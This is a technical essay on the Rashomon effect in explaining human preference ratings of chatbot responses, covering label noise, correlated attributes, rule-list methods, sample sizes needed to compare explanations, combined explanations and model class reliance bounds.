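One might expect random errors in ratings to hurt every explanation equally and leave the gaps between them unchanged. In fact the gaps shrink. Suppose that chance reverses each rating with probability ρ, and that an explanation has an error rate of L on the ratings before this happens. Its expected error rate on the noisy ratings is

L(1 − ρ) + (1 − L)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L

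The difference between any two explanations' error rates is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. If one explanation has an error rate of 10% and another 20%, reversing a quarter of the ratings (ρ = 0.25) raises them to 30% and 35%. With a tolerance of ε = 0.05, this noise brings the second explanation into the Rashomon set.

Noise also makes measured accuracy less reliable. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, prove that random label noise increases the variance of a model's loss. When each prediction is simply right or wrong, that variance is L(1 − L), where L is the error rate, so it rises from 0.09 at a 10% error rate to 0.21 at 30%. Higher variance leads to larger gaps between training and test accuracy. An analyst who notices such a gap will usually switch to a simpler class of models, where a larger fraction of the models tends to be nearly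 as good as the best one. Semenova and colleagues call this fraction the Rashomon ratio, and they found that it fell as models became more complex, both for decision trees on 14 datasets and for linear models on six. The same reasoning plausibly applies to short rule lists, which are also a simple class.

The Rashomon set can grow even if the analyst keeps the same class of models. Semenova and colleagues added up to 25% label noise to 12 datasets and listed every near-optimal decision tree up to a fixed depth. On average, the number of such trees increased with the noise. This partly answers whether adding noise raises the Rashomon ratio, a question that *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) had left open.

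The trees' predictions also tended to diverge. Semenova and colleagues measure this by pattern diversity, the average share of cases on which two sets of predictions from the Rashomon set differ. If the best model has error L̂ on the sample, they prove that

diversity ≤ 2(L̂ + ε)(1 − L̂ − ε) + 2ε

With ε = 0.02, the upper limit on diversity is 25% when the best model has a 10% error rate and 51% when it has a 35% error rate, which is typical for rule lists. The actual diversity may be much lower. In the experiments, diversity rose with noise on most datasets but stayed about the same on two, probably because those were already noisy.

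Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for a link between noise and larger Rashomon sets comes more from experiments than from proofs. They also used tables of numbers and categories, such as credit records, rather than text. But the votes of a rule list form such a table, and Clifford and colleagues tested a small decision tree over such votes as one of their executors.

Data with little noise can also have a large Rashomon set. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, give the example of MNIST, a clean dataset of handwritten digits on which almost every method does well because the classes are far apart. They expect very small Rashomon sets when a complicated function generates the labels without any noise, which is far from how human ratings arise.

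### Attributes that occur together

If two attributes usually rise and fall together, rules based on them make the same prediction on most pairs. In the earlier example of length and detail, the rules agreed on 90 of 100 pairs, which corresponds to a correlation of r = 0.8. In a regression on both attributes, this correlation multiplies the variance of each coefficient by about 1/(1 − r²), or 2.8, so an analyst needs nearly three times as many ratings to estimate each effect as precisely as with uncorrelated attributes. At r = 0.95, the factor is about ten.

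Movva and colleagues report that length-like features emerge as preferences when the analysis does not control for length, and the same overlap explains why. They give no figures for this, and the appendix they cite for it covers other robustness checks.

Whether to control for length depends on an assumption about causes. If detail makes answers longer and raters like long answers, part of the effect of detail comes through length, and controlling for length removes that part. But if models pad some answers without adding anything useful, leaving out the control attributes an effect of length to detail. The ratings alone are not enough to determine which assumption is right.

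A single feature can also combine several attributes. For example, one feature that Movva and colleagues compare across datasets is "provides a long, heavily structured response with headings, lists, and stylistic formatting". A positive coefficient would not show whether raters like the length, the structure or both.

Sometimes a dataset contains enough variation to separate two attributes. On Arena, avoiding sexual descriptions lowers a response's win rate by 14 points. Raters might have been penalizing refusals instead, since a response that refuses a sexual request also avoids sexual descriptions. Movva and colleagues checked by controlling for refusals and, separately, by removing the 8.8% of pairs in which either response explicitly refused. The effect persisted in both analyses.

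How often attributes separate depends largely on how the dataset's creators generated the responses. The responses in PRISM came from many models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, one model was prompted to write four responses with diverse values, and these differ more in topic and less in style. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, found that responses sampled in the usual way are too alike for alignment methods to learn some common human preferences. Collecting more ratings of those responses would not add the missing variation.

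### An older form of the problem in psychology

Psychologists met this problem when they fitted equations to expert judgements. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Paul Hoffman (1960) argued that a weighted sum of the information available to a clinician can predict their judgements without describing the reasoning behind them. Hoffman took "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures, just as an equation and a clinician can produce the same judgements by different processes.

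In *Linear Models in Decision Making* (1974), Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan helped explain why such equations are so hard to tell apart. They chose the weights in linear equations at random, fixing only whether each variable counted for or against the outcome. On average, these equations predicted outcomes about as well as equations fitted to experts' judgements, and equations that weighted every variable equally predicted outcomes better still.

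Correlated variables are one reason for this. Take two standardised attributes, such as length and detail, with correlation r. One formula gives length three times the weight of detail, and the other does the reverse. The correlation between their scores is

(6 + 10r)/(10 + 6r)

This equals 0.6 when the attributes are uncorrelated and 0.95 when r = 0.8. If the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the two formulas pick different responses on about 30% of pairs when the attributes are uncorrelated, but only 11% when r = 0.8. An analyst would still draw opposite conclusions from the two formulas about what raters care about most. Reversing the sign of a weight would change the predictions far more, so ratings often show more clearly whether people like an attribute than how much it matters relative to others.

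Statisticians had noticed this before Breiman named it. Rudin recalls that Breiman quoted McCullagh and Nelder, who wrote in 1989 that data "will often point with almost equal emphasis on several possible models".

### Many wordings for one rule

Unlike equations, written rules can also tie because the same rule can be worded in several ways. If each rule in a five-rule list has four acceptable wordings, the list has 4⁵ = 1,024 versions, all with nearly the same accuracy. In one list that Clifford and colleagues chose by the rules' individual scores, five of the first ten rules are about giving concrete examples or specific details, and they differ mainly in their exceptions.

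Counting every version as a separate explanation would exaggerate the ambiguity. To avoid this, Semenova and colleagues' experiments also count the distinct patterns of predictions in the Rashomon set, so that models with identical predictions count once. An analyst could treat rule lists the same way. But small differences in wording can matter. One of the five rules makes an exception for details that "reduce clarity" and another for requests that are hypothetical or emphasise simplicity, so the two could favour different responses to a hypothetical question.

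When a model annotator applies the same rule twice, it reverses its choice about a fifth of the time, so two wordings could disagree that often even if they mean the same thing. To show that their meanings differ, an analyst would need to find more disagreement between the wordings than between repeated runs of each one.

Ratings also leave open how many rules an analyst should ask for. Movva and colleagues tried autoencoders with 16 to 128 features. On Community Alignment, going from 32 to 128 features raised the number that were distinct and well described from 24 to 72. On average across their seven datasets, the larger autoencoders predicted ratings no better. A report with 24 features and one with 72 could therefore come from equally predictive autoencoders.

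### How many ratings a comparison needs

The fair way to compare two rule lists is to apply both to the same pairs. When the lists disagree on a pair, exactly one is right. Each pair scores +1 if only the first list is right, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if they agree. If the lists disagree on a share d of pairs and the first list's true accuracy is higher by δ, the average score is δ and the average squared score is d. The variance is therefore d − δ², and the standard error of the measured accuracy difference over n pairs is √((d − δ²)/n).

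A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference when the average score is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of this happening, the true difference must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

n ≈ 7.84 (d − δ²)/δ²

The table shows the number of pairs for several values of d and δ.

| True difference in accuracy (δ) | Lists disagree on 10% of pairs | 27% of pairs | 40% of pairs |
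|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,800 | 21,200 | 31,400 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 5,300 | 7,800 |
| 3 points | 900 | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 5 points | 300 | 800 | 1,200 |

The middle column uses the rate at which a language-model judge and a majority vote disagreed when Clifford and colleagues applied both to the same list. Results from two different lists could differ more or less often, so 5,300 is a rough estimate of the pairs needed to detect a two-point difference.

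Clifford and colleagues tested their lists on 128 pairs from AlpacaEval and 400 each from PRISM and Arena. At d = 0.27, a difference must be at least seven points for a test on 400 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and about 12 points for a test on 128 pairs. A test on 400 pairs would miss a true two-point difference about seven times in eight. With a judge, the six PRISM lists spanned less than five points, so a test of this size cannot reliably separate even the best from the worst.

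Two lists may differ in accuracy even if a test finds no difference. Under the same assumption about d, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the two matched PRISM lists is about five points, so either could be several points better than the other. An analyst would need about 5,800 pairs to have an 80% chance of showing that two equally accurate lists are within two points of each other, slightly more than the 5,300 needed to detect a two-point difference. Comparing all six lists with one another requires 15 tests, which raises the chance of a false alarm, so each test needs a stricter threshold. Dividing the 5% significance level by 15 raises the number of pairs needed to detect a two-point difference to about 9,600.

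AlpacaEval has only 648 pairs, too few to reach these numbers, but Movva and colleagues used two public releases of Arena ratings that together contain about 240,000 pairs. Having a judge apply two lists to 5,300 pairs would cost only about $7 at the average prices and prompt lengths that Clifford and colleagues report.

Asking several people to rate each pair makes the ratings more reliable, but it is a less efficient way to break a tie than collecting single ratings on more pairs. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) measures reliability by the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from the responses and not from the raters. For text, this was 0.24 with a single rater and 0.74 with the average of about nine. But suppose that, on every pair where the lists disagree, raters have a 53.7% chance of preferring the response that the better list predicts,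 which is the average implied by d = 0.27 and δ = 0.02. Taking the majority of nine raters would then reduce the requirement to about 870 pairs, but that would take 7,800 ratings, compared with 5,300 if each pair were rated once.

All these calculations assume that the pairs are independent. If each person rates many pairs, or many pairs share a prompt, an analyst needs more pairs.

### Ties that more ratings cannot break

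A tie may exist only because the sample is small. If one list is two points more accurate, a large enough test will show it. Detecting half that difference takes roughly four times as many pairs, so breaking such a tie can require many ratings, though each new one helps. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) cites a proof that learning from finite data always leaves some ambiguity of this sort.

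Other ties would remain even with unlimited ratings of the same kind. Two rules may always pick the same response because the models that wrote the responses never produce one attribute without the other, in which case d = 0 and no rating can favour either rule. If the rules instead disagree on some pairs but raters divide evenly between them, as in the length-and-detail example, then δ = 0 and the required sample is infinite. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) discusses models of this general kind, and a larger test set from the same source would not help to choose between them.

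Ganesh and colleagues make a related distinction between two ways data lose information about the world. Some is lost because the sample is finite, and better data or algorithms can reduce that loss. The rest is lost in the process that generates the data, a loss they call irreducible. For ratings, it is irreducible only while that process stays the same, and researchers can change the process by showing people different responses or recording different information about the raters.

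Recording who gave each rating can distinguish rules that appear equally accurate only because the ratings were pooled. If half the raters favour length and the other half detail, the two rules may have equal accuracy overall even though each is clearly better for its own group. Community Alignment identifies its raters, and the median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. That is still little evidence about one person, because rules that disagree on a tenth of pairs would differ on only two or three of 26. An analyst would therefore have to combine many raters with similar tastes. If the longer response is always the more detailed one, combining raters will not help, and the analyst needs new pairs in which the longer response is less detailed.

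## The case for reporting one explanation, chosen or combined

Some explanations will remain tied however many ratings an analyst collects, and the analyst still has to report something. Analysts usually publish one rule list, often just by default. There are good arguments for doing so, and the researchers who built these methods have made several.

### What a single list is good for

A developer can read one list and act on it. The two tied PRISM lists together contain 60 rules, and a report that printed every good list would be almost as hard to use as the raw ratings. When Movva and colleagues showed three outside machine-learning researchers the 47 features that significantly predicted ratings in five datasets, the researchers judged all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful. These judgments measure usefulness to a developer and provide little evidence about what influenced the raters.

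Anyone can also test a published rule on new ratings. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate rules from 1,000 pairs, picked out those that looked like undesirable biases, and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. A rule favouring responses that emphasise neutrality over information matched 58.0% of the PRISM ratings to which it applied, but only 40.8% of those in Chatbot Arena. It applied to about 3,500 pairs in PRISM and 520 in Chatbot Arena, too many for chance to explain either figure. These figures would be the same if other lists of rules were equally good, or if the rule belonged to no list.

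Findeis and colleagues explicitly make no causal claim from such results, and their software displays a warning about misinterpretation whenever it produces a list. They defend the results by arguing that a harmful rule that predicts the ratings is worrying even if no rater followed it, because a reward model trained on the same ratings may learn it. Movva and colleagues make the same point.

This defence covers only the biases that a list contains. Findeis and colleagues consider their method "very unlikely" to find every harmful bias and warn that a list without harmful biases does not prove that the data has none. They expect it to find prominent biases more reliably than subtle ones. Social and cultural biases are especially easy to miss, since they often affect few pairs and coincide with other explanations. In their AlpacaEval experiment, rules favouring verbose or redundant responses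 appeared in three of six runs. If a single run finds this bias half the time, six runs would all miss it less than 2% of the time. An analyst looking for biases should therefore pool the rules from several runs, even if the final report contains one list.

The same authors also defend using a rule list to extend a small set of ratings to new responses. They built lists from 100 HH-RLHF ratings of helpfulness and 100 of harmlessness, and had GPT-4o-mini apply each to 1,000 new pairs of the same kind. The model matched the human ratings better with the list than without it. Other lists might have done equally well, but other reward models might too, and two rule lists are easier to compare than two sets of network parameters.

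Finally, a list can supply a hypothesis. The PRISM paper reported that participants born in one region ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually high, but did not explain why. Lists built from 30 of these participants' choices suggested that they liked its conciseness. Thirty pairs, with none held out for testing, cannot confirm this, but they give researchers a specific claim to check. Movva and colleagues similarly call their features "only a starting point" and advise readers to look at the response pairs behind each one.

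### Choosing by accuracy or stability

If only one list is to be published, accuracy may not be a reliable way to choose it, though it is the obvious one. With a language-model judge, the best of the six PRISM lists scored 70.3%, against an average of 68.2%. But the highest of six scores will exceed the average even if all six lists are equally good. If any two lists disagree on 27% of pairs, chance alone would put the winner about 2.3 points above the average on a 400-pair test, slightly more than the actual lead of 2.1 points. The winner also depends on the executor. GPT-5.4-mini's list comes first with a judge, and GPT-4o's with a majority vote.

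Choosing an explanation by its training accuracy is worse. The greedy procedure that Clifford and colleagues tested was the most accurate on the training ratings but lost that advantage on held-out ones. An analyst who chooses by held-out accuracy needs a third set of ratings to measure the chosen explanation's accuracy fairly.

None of this matters much if the aim is prediction, because when lists really tie, picking the wrong one barely reduces accuracy. For the same reason, a narrow win is almost no evidence of which list describes the raters.

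An analyst can also repeat the procedure and keep the rules that recur. Measuring how often a rule recurs takes more runs than researchers usually make. If a rule appears in three of six runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is 12% to 88%. About 100 runs would narrow this to within ten percentage points either way and would cost about $220, at the $2.20 per run that Findeis and colleagues report for AlpacaEval.

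Stability across runs is good evidence that a rule is not an accident of sampling. It is weaker evidence of what raters value, because a discoverer may tend to propose certain rules. If raters reward detail and detailed answers are nearly always long, a discoverer that detects length more readily than detail will repeatedly propose "prefer the longer response".

### Choosing the shortest list

Analysts often prefer the shorter of two equally accurate explanations. They can build this preference into the choice by minimising

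error(c) + λ·|c|

where |c| is the number of rules in list c and λ is the penalty per rule. Suppose that a list of five rules is 64% accurate and a list of 30 rules is 66% accurate. At λ = 0.001 the short list wins, with a score of 0.365 against 0.370. At λ = 0.0005 the long one wins, with 0.355 against 0.3625. So the result depends on λ, and the ratings do not supply its value. Inverse Constitutional AI uses a fixed limit instead, usually five rules. Clifford and colleagues settled on 30 after finding that the accuracy of a majority vote over refined rules improved little beyond 20 to 30. On Chatbot Arena it even fell, because weaker rules began to outvote better ones.

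The best argument for a penalty is that short lists overfit less. There are about 75 million ways to choose five rules from a pool of 100, and about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to choose 30, which gives the longer list far more chances to fit noise. If M lists are possible and there are N training ratings, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that no list's true accuracy falls below its training accuracy by more than

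√((ln M + ln 20)/(2N))

With 800 ratings, this margin is 11 points for five-rule lists and 20 points for 30-rule lists. (The guarantee assumes that the pool was fixed before anyone saw the ratings. A discoverer that writes rules from those same ratings weakens it.)

This is a reason to trust a short list's predictions more before testing them. Once both lists have been tested on enough new ratings, we know their accuracy directly, and the shorter one loses this advantage. The argument also doesn't address what raters had in mind. Someone who believes that raters work quickly and apply one or two criteria has a reason to expect a short list to be true, but that belief has to come from something other than the ratings.

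The number of rules is a poor measure of simplicity. One of the refined rules favours the "most correct and complete essential information, unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". It counts as one rule but contains two criteria and an exception. Simplicity also depends on the executor, since a majority vote needs a far larger decision tree than a priority vote over the same rules. A penalty per rule also cannot separate the two tied PRISM lists, because each has 30 rules.

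### Why a large Rashomon set favours simple models

Rudin and colleagues use the Rashomon effect to make a more ambitious argument for simplicity. They argue that when many models are equally good, some are probably simple, so analysts rarely have to give up accuracy to get a model they can read.

1. Take a class of complex models that contains a class of simpler ones, and assume that every complex model lies within some distance δ of a simple one. Shallow decision trees, for example, can approximate most deeper ones.
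2. Fit as many balls of radius δ as possible inside the Rashomon set of the complex class, with their centres at least 2δ apart so that the balls do not overlap.
3. By the assumption, each ball contains a simple model. The Rashomon set therefore contains at least as many simple models as balls, and a larger set has room for more balls.

Their example is a dataset of loan applicants from the credit-scoring company FICO. A decision tree with seven leaves predicts defaults with roughly 72% accuracy, about the same as boosted trees (72.3%) and an eight-layer neural network (72.2%).

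For ratings, the argument requires every good predictor to be close to some short rule list. Results from Movva and colleagues suggest that whether this holds depends on the dataset. Their readable features did nearly as well as a reward model on Arena. They did much worse on HH-RLHF, so either no short list matches the reward model there or their method failed to find one. Rudin and colleagues make their case mainly for noisy tabular data, not for text.

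Even where the assumption holds, it implies that several simple and accurate models exist, so simplicity does not single one out. For example, besides the tree, Rudin and colleagues fitted an additive model to the FICO data, which sums a separate score for each of 11 variables and was 72.3% accurate. Both models are easy to read, but the tree predicts entirely from combinations of variables while the additive model uses no combinations, so they imply opposite conclusions about whether the variables interact.

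The success of a simple model also does not show that the process behind the data is simple. Semenova and colleagues found that noise tends to push analysts towards simpler models and to enlarge the Rashomon set. Raters with complicated reasons and inconsistent judgements could therefore produce ratings that a five-rule list predicts as well as any other model. This evidence suggests that the main advantage of a simple list is that it is easier to check and correct, and an analyst who prefers one should give that as the reason.

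### Choosing by domain knowledge

In the usual approach to machine learning, any model in the Rashomon set is acceptable, because equally complex models should generalise equally well to data from the same source. Rudin and colleagues consider this too narrow because real data contain errors and gaps that an expert may notice, and because, in their experience, users are rarely satisfied with the first readable model they see. They recommend computing the whole Rashomon set and letting the user pick a model that fits what is already known. The interactive tool TimberTrek, for example, displays the 1,365 best small decision trees for COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending.

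Once an annotator has applied a pool of 100 rules to every pair, a computer could score all 75 million five-rule majority votes, though nobody can enumerate every possible rule list in English. An analyst could then search the votes that predict well for a list that makes sense. Knowledge of the raters and their prompts would help. Movva and colleagues used such knowledge to reach a plausible reading of the apparent dislike of sustainability in Community Alignment.

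But much less is known about raters than about borrowers. A lender can require that missed payments never lower the predicted risk of default, and few experts would object. Experts don't similarly agree on whether people like length for its own sake, which is often what the analyst set out to learn. If the analyst assumes an answer, it will appear in the published list as though the ratings had supported it. An analyst can also cite "domain knowledge" to justify choosing the list with the most welcome message.

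Asking people which rules they like does not solve this problem. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compared rules from Inverse Constitutional AI with those from a method that also draws on people's reasons and values. Participants who judged the rules one at a time showed no significant preference for either set. Factuality ranked tenth among the 20 rules judged individually, although it was an important consideration when participants chose between whole lists. Approval therefore depends on how the rules are presented, and it does not show which rules explain earlier ratings.

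### Combining explanations

Breiman's answer to the Rashomon effect was to combine many competing models rather than choose one, which he argued reduces the non-uniqueness and improves accuracy. In bagging, each decision tree learns from a different random resample of the data, and the trees vote. Random forests also restrict each split in a tree to a random subset of the variables, which makes the trees more varied.

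Rule lists can vote in the same way. Suppose that three lists have the same accuracy. On some pairs, two lists outvote the third, and either the two are right (on a share *a* of all pairs) or the third is right (on a share *b*). The vote is then more accurate than a single list by

(a − b)/3

If the lists are each 65% accurate and make their errors independently, *a* is 44%, *b* is 24%, and the vote is 72% accurate. If they make the same errors, both shares are zero and the vote stays at 65%. Lists built from the same ratings are likely to share many errors, especially on pairs where the rater's choice was unusual or careless. The combined explanation is also harder to read, since three 30-rule lists add up to 90 rules.

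Explanations can also be combined earlier, when the rules are being written. In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) have a language model play several personas that debate why one response beat the other. The researchers derive rules from the competing rationales and apply them with a language-model judge or a decision tree. They argue that the "single-pass explanations" of Inverse Constitutional AI miss much of the nuance in complex decisions. On two collections of creative-writing preferences, MuCE-Pref and LiTBench, the method predicted choices better on average than earlier rule-based methods and than prompting a model to deliberate.

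A debate should make the discoverer less likely to overlook a good rule, but it doesn't bring in new evidence about the raters. The personas' reasons are guesses, and if one model plays all the personas, they may share its blind spots. Kingslin and colleagues also report that language-model annotators prefer the resulting lists. This may mean the lists are clearer, but a model's approval is even weaker evidence of the raters' reasons than survey participants' approval.

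### RashomonLLM

The most elaborate attempt at combination is RashomonLLM, which Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, built to explain tables of data. Three language-model agents work in a loop:

1. **Explanation.** The first agent reads labelled examples and writes a short list of conditional rules. In each round, the procedure hides a random 20% of the variables so that the agent does not always rely on the same ones.
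2. **Prediction.** The second agent predicts outcomes by following those rules.
3. **Reflection.** The third agent reads a sample of the wrong predictions and rewrites the explanation to correct them. The design assumes that mistakes come from the explanation and not from the agent applying it.

The loop repeats until the prediction error stops falling. Li runs it from many differently worded starting prompts, keeping 50 explanations by default. The method then splits these into individual claims, such as "a high balance raises the risk of leaving when tenure is low", and counts how many explanations include each one. Claims found in more than 50% of the explanations go into the final explanation.

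Li tested the method on customer, clinical and click records. None of the three applications involves ratings of text.

| Application | Records | Measure | RashomonLLM | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which bank customers leave | 165,034 | Accuracy | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Event-free survival after a blood stem-cell transplant | 28,800 | Typical error (root mean square) | 19.8 months | 20.4 months |
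| Clicks on live streams | About 9.8 million | Accuracy | 77.1% | 76.1% |

On the click data, combining explanations raised accuracy from 75.5% with one explanation, just below the best competitor, to 76.5% with ten and 77.1% with 50. Adding another 50 did not improve accuracy. Replacing the single explanation with irrelevant text of the same length reduced accuracy to 71.1%, so the content of the explanation mattered more than the number of explanations.

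Revision also improved accuracy in the click data. The first explanation tied clicking to expensive phones and was 66.8% accurate on a validation sample. One round of reflection dropped that condition and raised accuracy to 74.7%. In the bank data, explanations that had not been through reflection lowered the language model's accuracy to 83.8%, from 90.3% with no explanation.

These results support the claim that combined explanations can help prediction. Li also wants the explanations to be faithful, meaning close to the true relationships in the data, but the argument that such explanations can be found is weaker. The proof assumes that an explanation far from the truth cannot lead to near-optimal predictions. The Rashomon effect is a reason to doubt this assumption. In the example of length and detail, both rules are 65% accurate, so if raters respond only to detail, an explanation based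 on length is wrong but predicts just as well.

Li tests faithfulness directly on artificial credit scores computed from a known formula. The explanations' ranking of the four variables by importance nearly matched the true one, with a rank correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.71 for SHAP, a standard method of dividing a prediction among its inputs. But the four variables were generated independently, whereas attributes of responses are usually correlated, which is a large part of why different rule lists predict equally well.

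Li makes no causal claim and leaves text for future work, suggesting that text could first be converted into interpretable features. Rule votes or the features of Movva and colleagues might work as those features, so the method could probably be adapted to ratings. It is not yet known whether the adapted method would improve on a single good list.

### When combined explanations tie

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici object that combining explanations may only replace the choice among explanations with a choice among ensembles, since several different ensembles can also perform equally well. Li answers a related objection, that a combined explanation is still one explanation and can fail when the data change, by arguing that the consensus draws on independent explanations and so is wrong in fewer cases as more are added. But the explanations all come from one language model and one dataset, and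 adding more will not remove an error that most of them share.

A better reply to Fisher and colleagues is that large ensembles built the same way should resemble one another. Suppose a claim appears in 60% of all the explanations a procedure could produce. In an ensemble of 50 explanations, a majority will contain the claim about 90% of the time, so two separately built ensembles will disagree about including it in roughly 18% of cases. With 500 explanations, they would almost never disagree. Ensembles would still often disagree about claims with support very close to 50%, which is a reason to publish the level of support beside each claim. Li repeated the training on click data with five random seeds and found that accuracy varied little (a standard deviation of 0.4 points), but that comparison did not cover whether the runs produced the same claims.

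Requiring majority support can also produce a list that no single run proposed. If one explanation cites accuracy and detail, another cites detail and tone, and a third cites accuracy and tone, each attribute appears in two of the three explanations, so the consensus includes all three attributes. If half the explanations cite length and the other half cite detail, neither attribute has a majority, so the consensus omits both. The analyst therefore has to test the combined list on held-out ratings, because it may not predict them well even if the original explanations do.

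Larger ensembles do not remove differences between procedures. If DeepSeek tends to propose rules about empathy and GPT-4o-mini tends to propose rules about practical advice, 50 runs of each would give two stable lists that still differ. The analyst could pool the runs, but 40 from DeepSeek and ten from GPT-4o-mini may produce a different majority than the reverse. If both mixtures predict the ratings equally well, the analyst cannot use the ratings to choose between them.

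## The case for reporting bounds over all good explanations

When the ratings do not settle which explanation or ensemble to report, the analyst can report what all the good explanations share rather than choose one. On this view, the analyst should find every explanation that predicts well enough and assert only what is true of all of them. For example, the analyst can report that detail matters for predicting the ratings if every good rule list depends on it, but should report that the ratings leave the question open if some good lists do not use it.

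### Model reliance and its range

To put this into practice, an analyst needs a measure of how much an explanation depends on an attribute. Fisher and colleagues take a model f and scramble one of its inputs, giving each case the value that belongs to another case. The input keeps its overall distribution but no longer carries any information about the outcome. Model reliance compares the model's error before and after:

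MR(f) = (error of f with the input scrambled) / (error of f on the original data)

A value of 1 means the model does not rely on the input, and a value of 2 means its error doubles when the input is scrambled. The value can fall below 1 if the model uses the input the wrong way round, so that scrambling it improves the predictions. Such a model is rarely among the best, because a model that ignored the input would usually do at least as well.

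Fisher and colleagues estimate reliance from a sample by combining each case's value of the input with the outcome and other inputs of every other case. With 100 rated pairs, this gives 9,900 combinations. They leave out the 100 original combinations because including them would bias the estimate. In large samples, dividing the cases in half and swapping the input's values between the halves takes less computation.

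Model class reliance is the range of these values over the Rashomon set R(ε):

[MCR₋, MCR₊] = [minimum of MR(f), maximum of MR(f)], for f in R(ε)

If the minimum is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the input. If the maximum is close to 1, no good model relies on it much, and an analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the range starts at 1 and extends well above it, some good models use the input and others do not. The range depends on the class, the data and the tolerance, not on which algorithm the analyst would have used to pick a single model.

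Fisher and colleagues advise fixing the reference model in advance or choosing it on separate data. The ideal reference would be the best model in the class, but nobody knows which one that is. Any other model in the class is a safe substitute because its error is at least as high, so the resulting set contains every model that would be in the set built from the ideal reference.

### Length, detail and the two together

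In the earlier example of 100 rated pairs, "prefer the longer response" and "prefer the more detailed response" each have an error of 0.35. If the two responses in each pair appear in random order, scrambling length makes the length rule's choice unrelated to the rating. Its error rises to 0.50, so its reliance on length is 0.50/0.35, or 1.43. The detail rule never uses length, so its reliance on length is 1.

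| | Original error | Error with length scrambled | Error with detail scrambled | Error with both scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prefer the longer response" | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| "Prefer the more detailed response" | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Range of reliance | – | 1 to 1.43 | 1 to 1.43 | 1.43 for both |

An analyst who reports bounds therefore cannot conclude that length matters, nor that detail does. But the analyst can also scramble several variables at once, and scrambling length and detail together raises both rules' error to 0.50. So for these two rules, the analyst can conclude that at least one of length and detail matters.

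A more common test of importance is to remove an input, refit the model and see whether accuracy falls. That test would be misleading here because the analyst could remove either length or detail and still reach 65% accuracy using the other, so neither would appear to matter. The range of reliance shows instead that the ratings do not determine which one matters.

Scrambling length also breaks its connection with detail, which creates many pairs of a kind rarely found in the data. Fisher and colleagues offer a conditional version of reliance that measures only the information an input adds to the others. In the example, an analyst would exchange lengths only between pairs in which the same response, A or B, is the more detailed one. The scrambled length would still point to the more detailed response in 90% of pairs. The length rule's error would rise to 0.38, for a reliance of only 1.09,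 so even a rule based entirely on length gets little from it that detail could not provide.

All these figures describe models, and applying them to the people who gave the ratings requires a further assumption. Fisher and colleagues faced the same problem with COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. They could not inspect the formula, so they studied a broad class of models that predict the score from public records. They assumed that at least one good model in the class relies on race and sex to the same degree as the real formula, even if the class does not contain the formula itself. If so, the range across good models must include the true value. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. For ratings, the corresponding assumption is that some good rule list relies on length as much as the raters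 do. This is weaker than assuming that the best list describes the raters, but the ratings cannot confirm it.

### Adding resampling

The range can change a great deal from one sample to another. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap samples from a dataset of 124 cases. Each sample contained 124 cases drawn with replacement, so some cases appeared several times and others not at all. The number of decision trees in the Rashomon set varied from ten to more than ten thousand across samples. They measured reliance as a difference in error, so 0 means no reliance. For one variable, the range was −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample and 0.33 to 0.36 in another. The first range suggests that a tree can be good without relying on the variable, while the second suggests that every good tree must rely on it.

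The length-and-detail example is unstable too. Across bootstrap samples of the 100 pairs, the gap between the two rules' accuracies has a standard deviation of about three percentage points. If the set includes only rules within two points of the better one, one of the two rules drops out in roughly four samples out of ten. An analyst who saw only one of those samples would conclude that length is essential if the length rule remained, which happens in half of them, and that length is irrelevant if the other rule remained.

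Donnelly and colleagues therefore combine the Rashomon set with resampling. For an input j, they calculate

RID_j(k) = average over bootstrap samples of (good models with reliance on j of at most k) / (all good models)

where the good models are those in each sample's own Rashomon set. As k increases, this traces out a cumulative distribution, from which an analyst can read off a median, an interval, or the share of good models that rely on the input at all. With 738 bootstrap samples, the estimated share is within five percentage points of the value that unlimited resampling would give, with 95% confidence. This guarantee covers only the error from using a limited number of bootstrap samples. It does not cover the possibility that the original cases were unrepresentative.

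In simulations with a known true process, intervals built from one dataset contained that process's reliance in 95% of tests on new data. The intervals were also more stable than the range alone. Across repeated noisy datasets, the median overlap between two intervals was 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.55 for the range.

The distribution addresses a different question from the range, though it can seem informative when the range is inconclusive. In a study of which genes predict the level of HIV activity in infected cells, the range for the gene LINC00486 included zero in 96.2% of bootstrap samples. The distribution gave a 78.4% probability that reliance on the gene was above zero, the highest of any gene. Donnelly and colleagues take this as strong evidence that good models need the gene, but in nearly every sample the range allowed for a good model that did not need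 it. The 78.4% is better read as a reason to study this gene before others, which is also how they use it.

The share of good models in which a feature matters is especially hard to interpret for written rules because one rule can have many wordings. Suppose a pool contains three wordings of the length rule and one of the detail rule, all equally accurate. Length then matters in 75% of the good one-rule lists. Adding a fourth wording of the length rule raises this to 80%, although nothing about the raters has changed. The range from 1 to 1.43 stays the same however many duplicates the pool contains. An analyst who wants to use the distribution should first merge rules whose votes are nearly identical.

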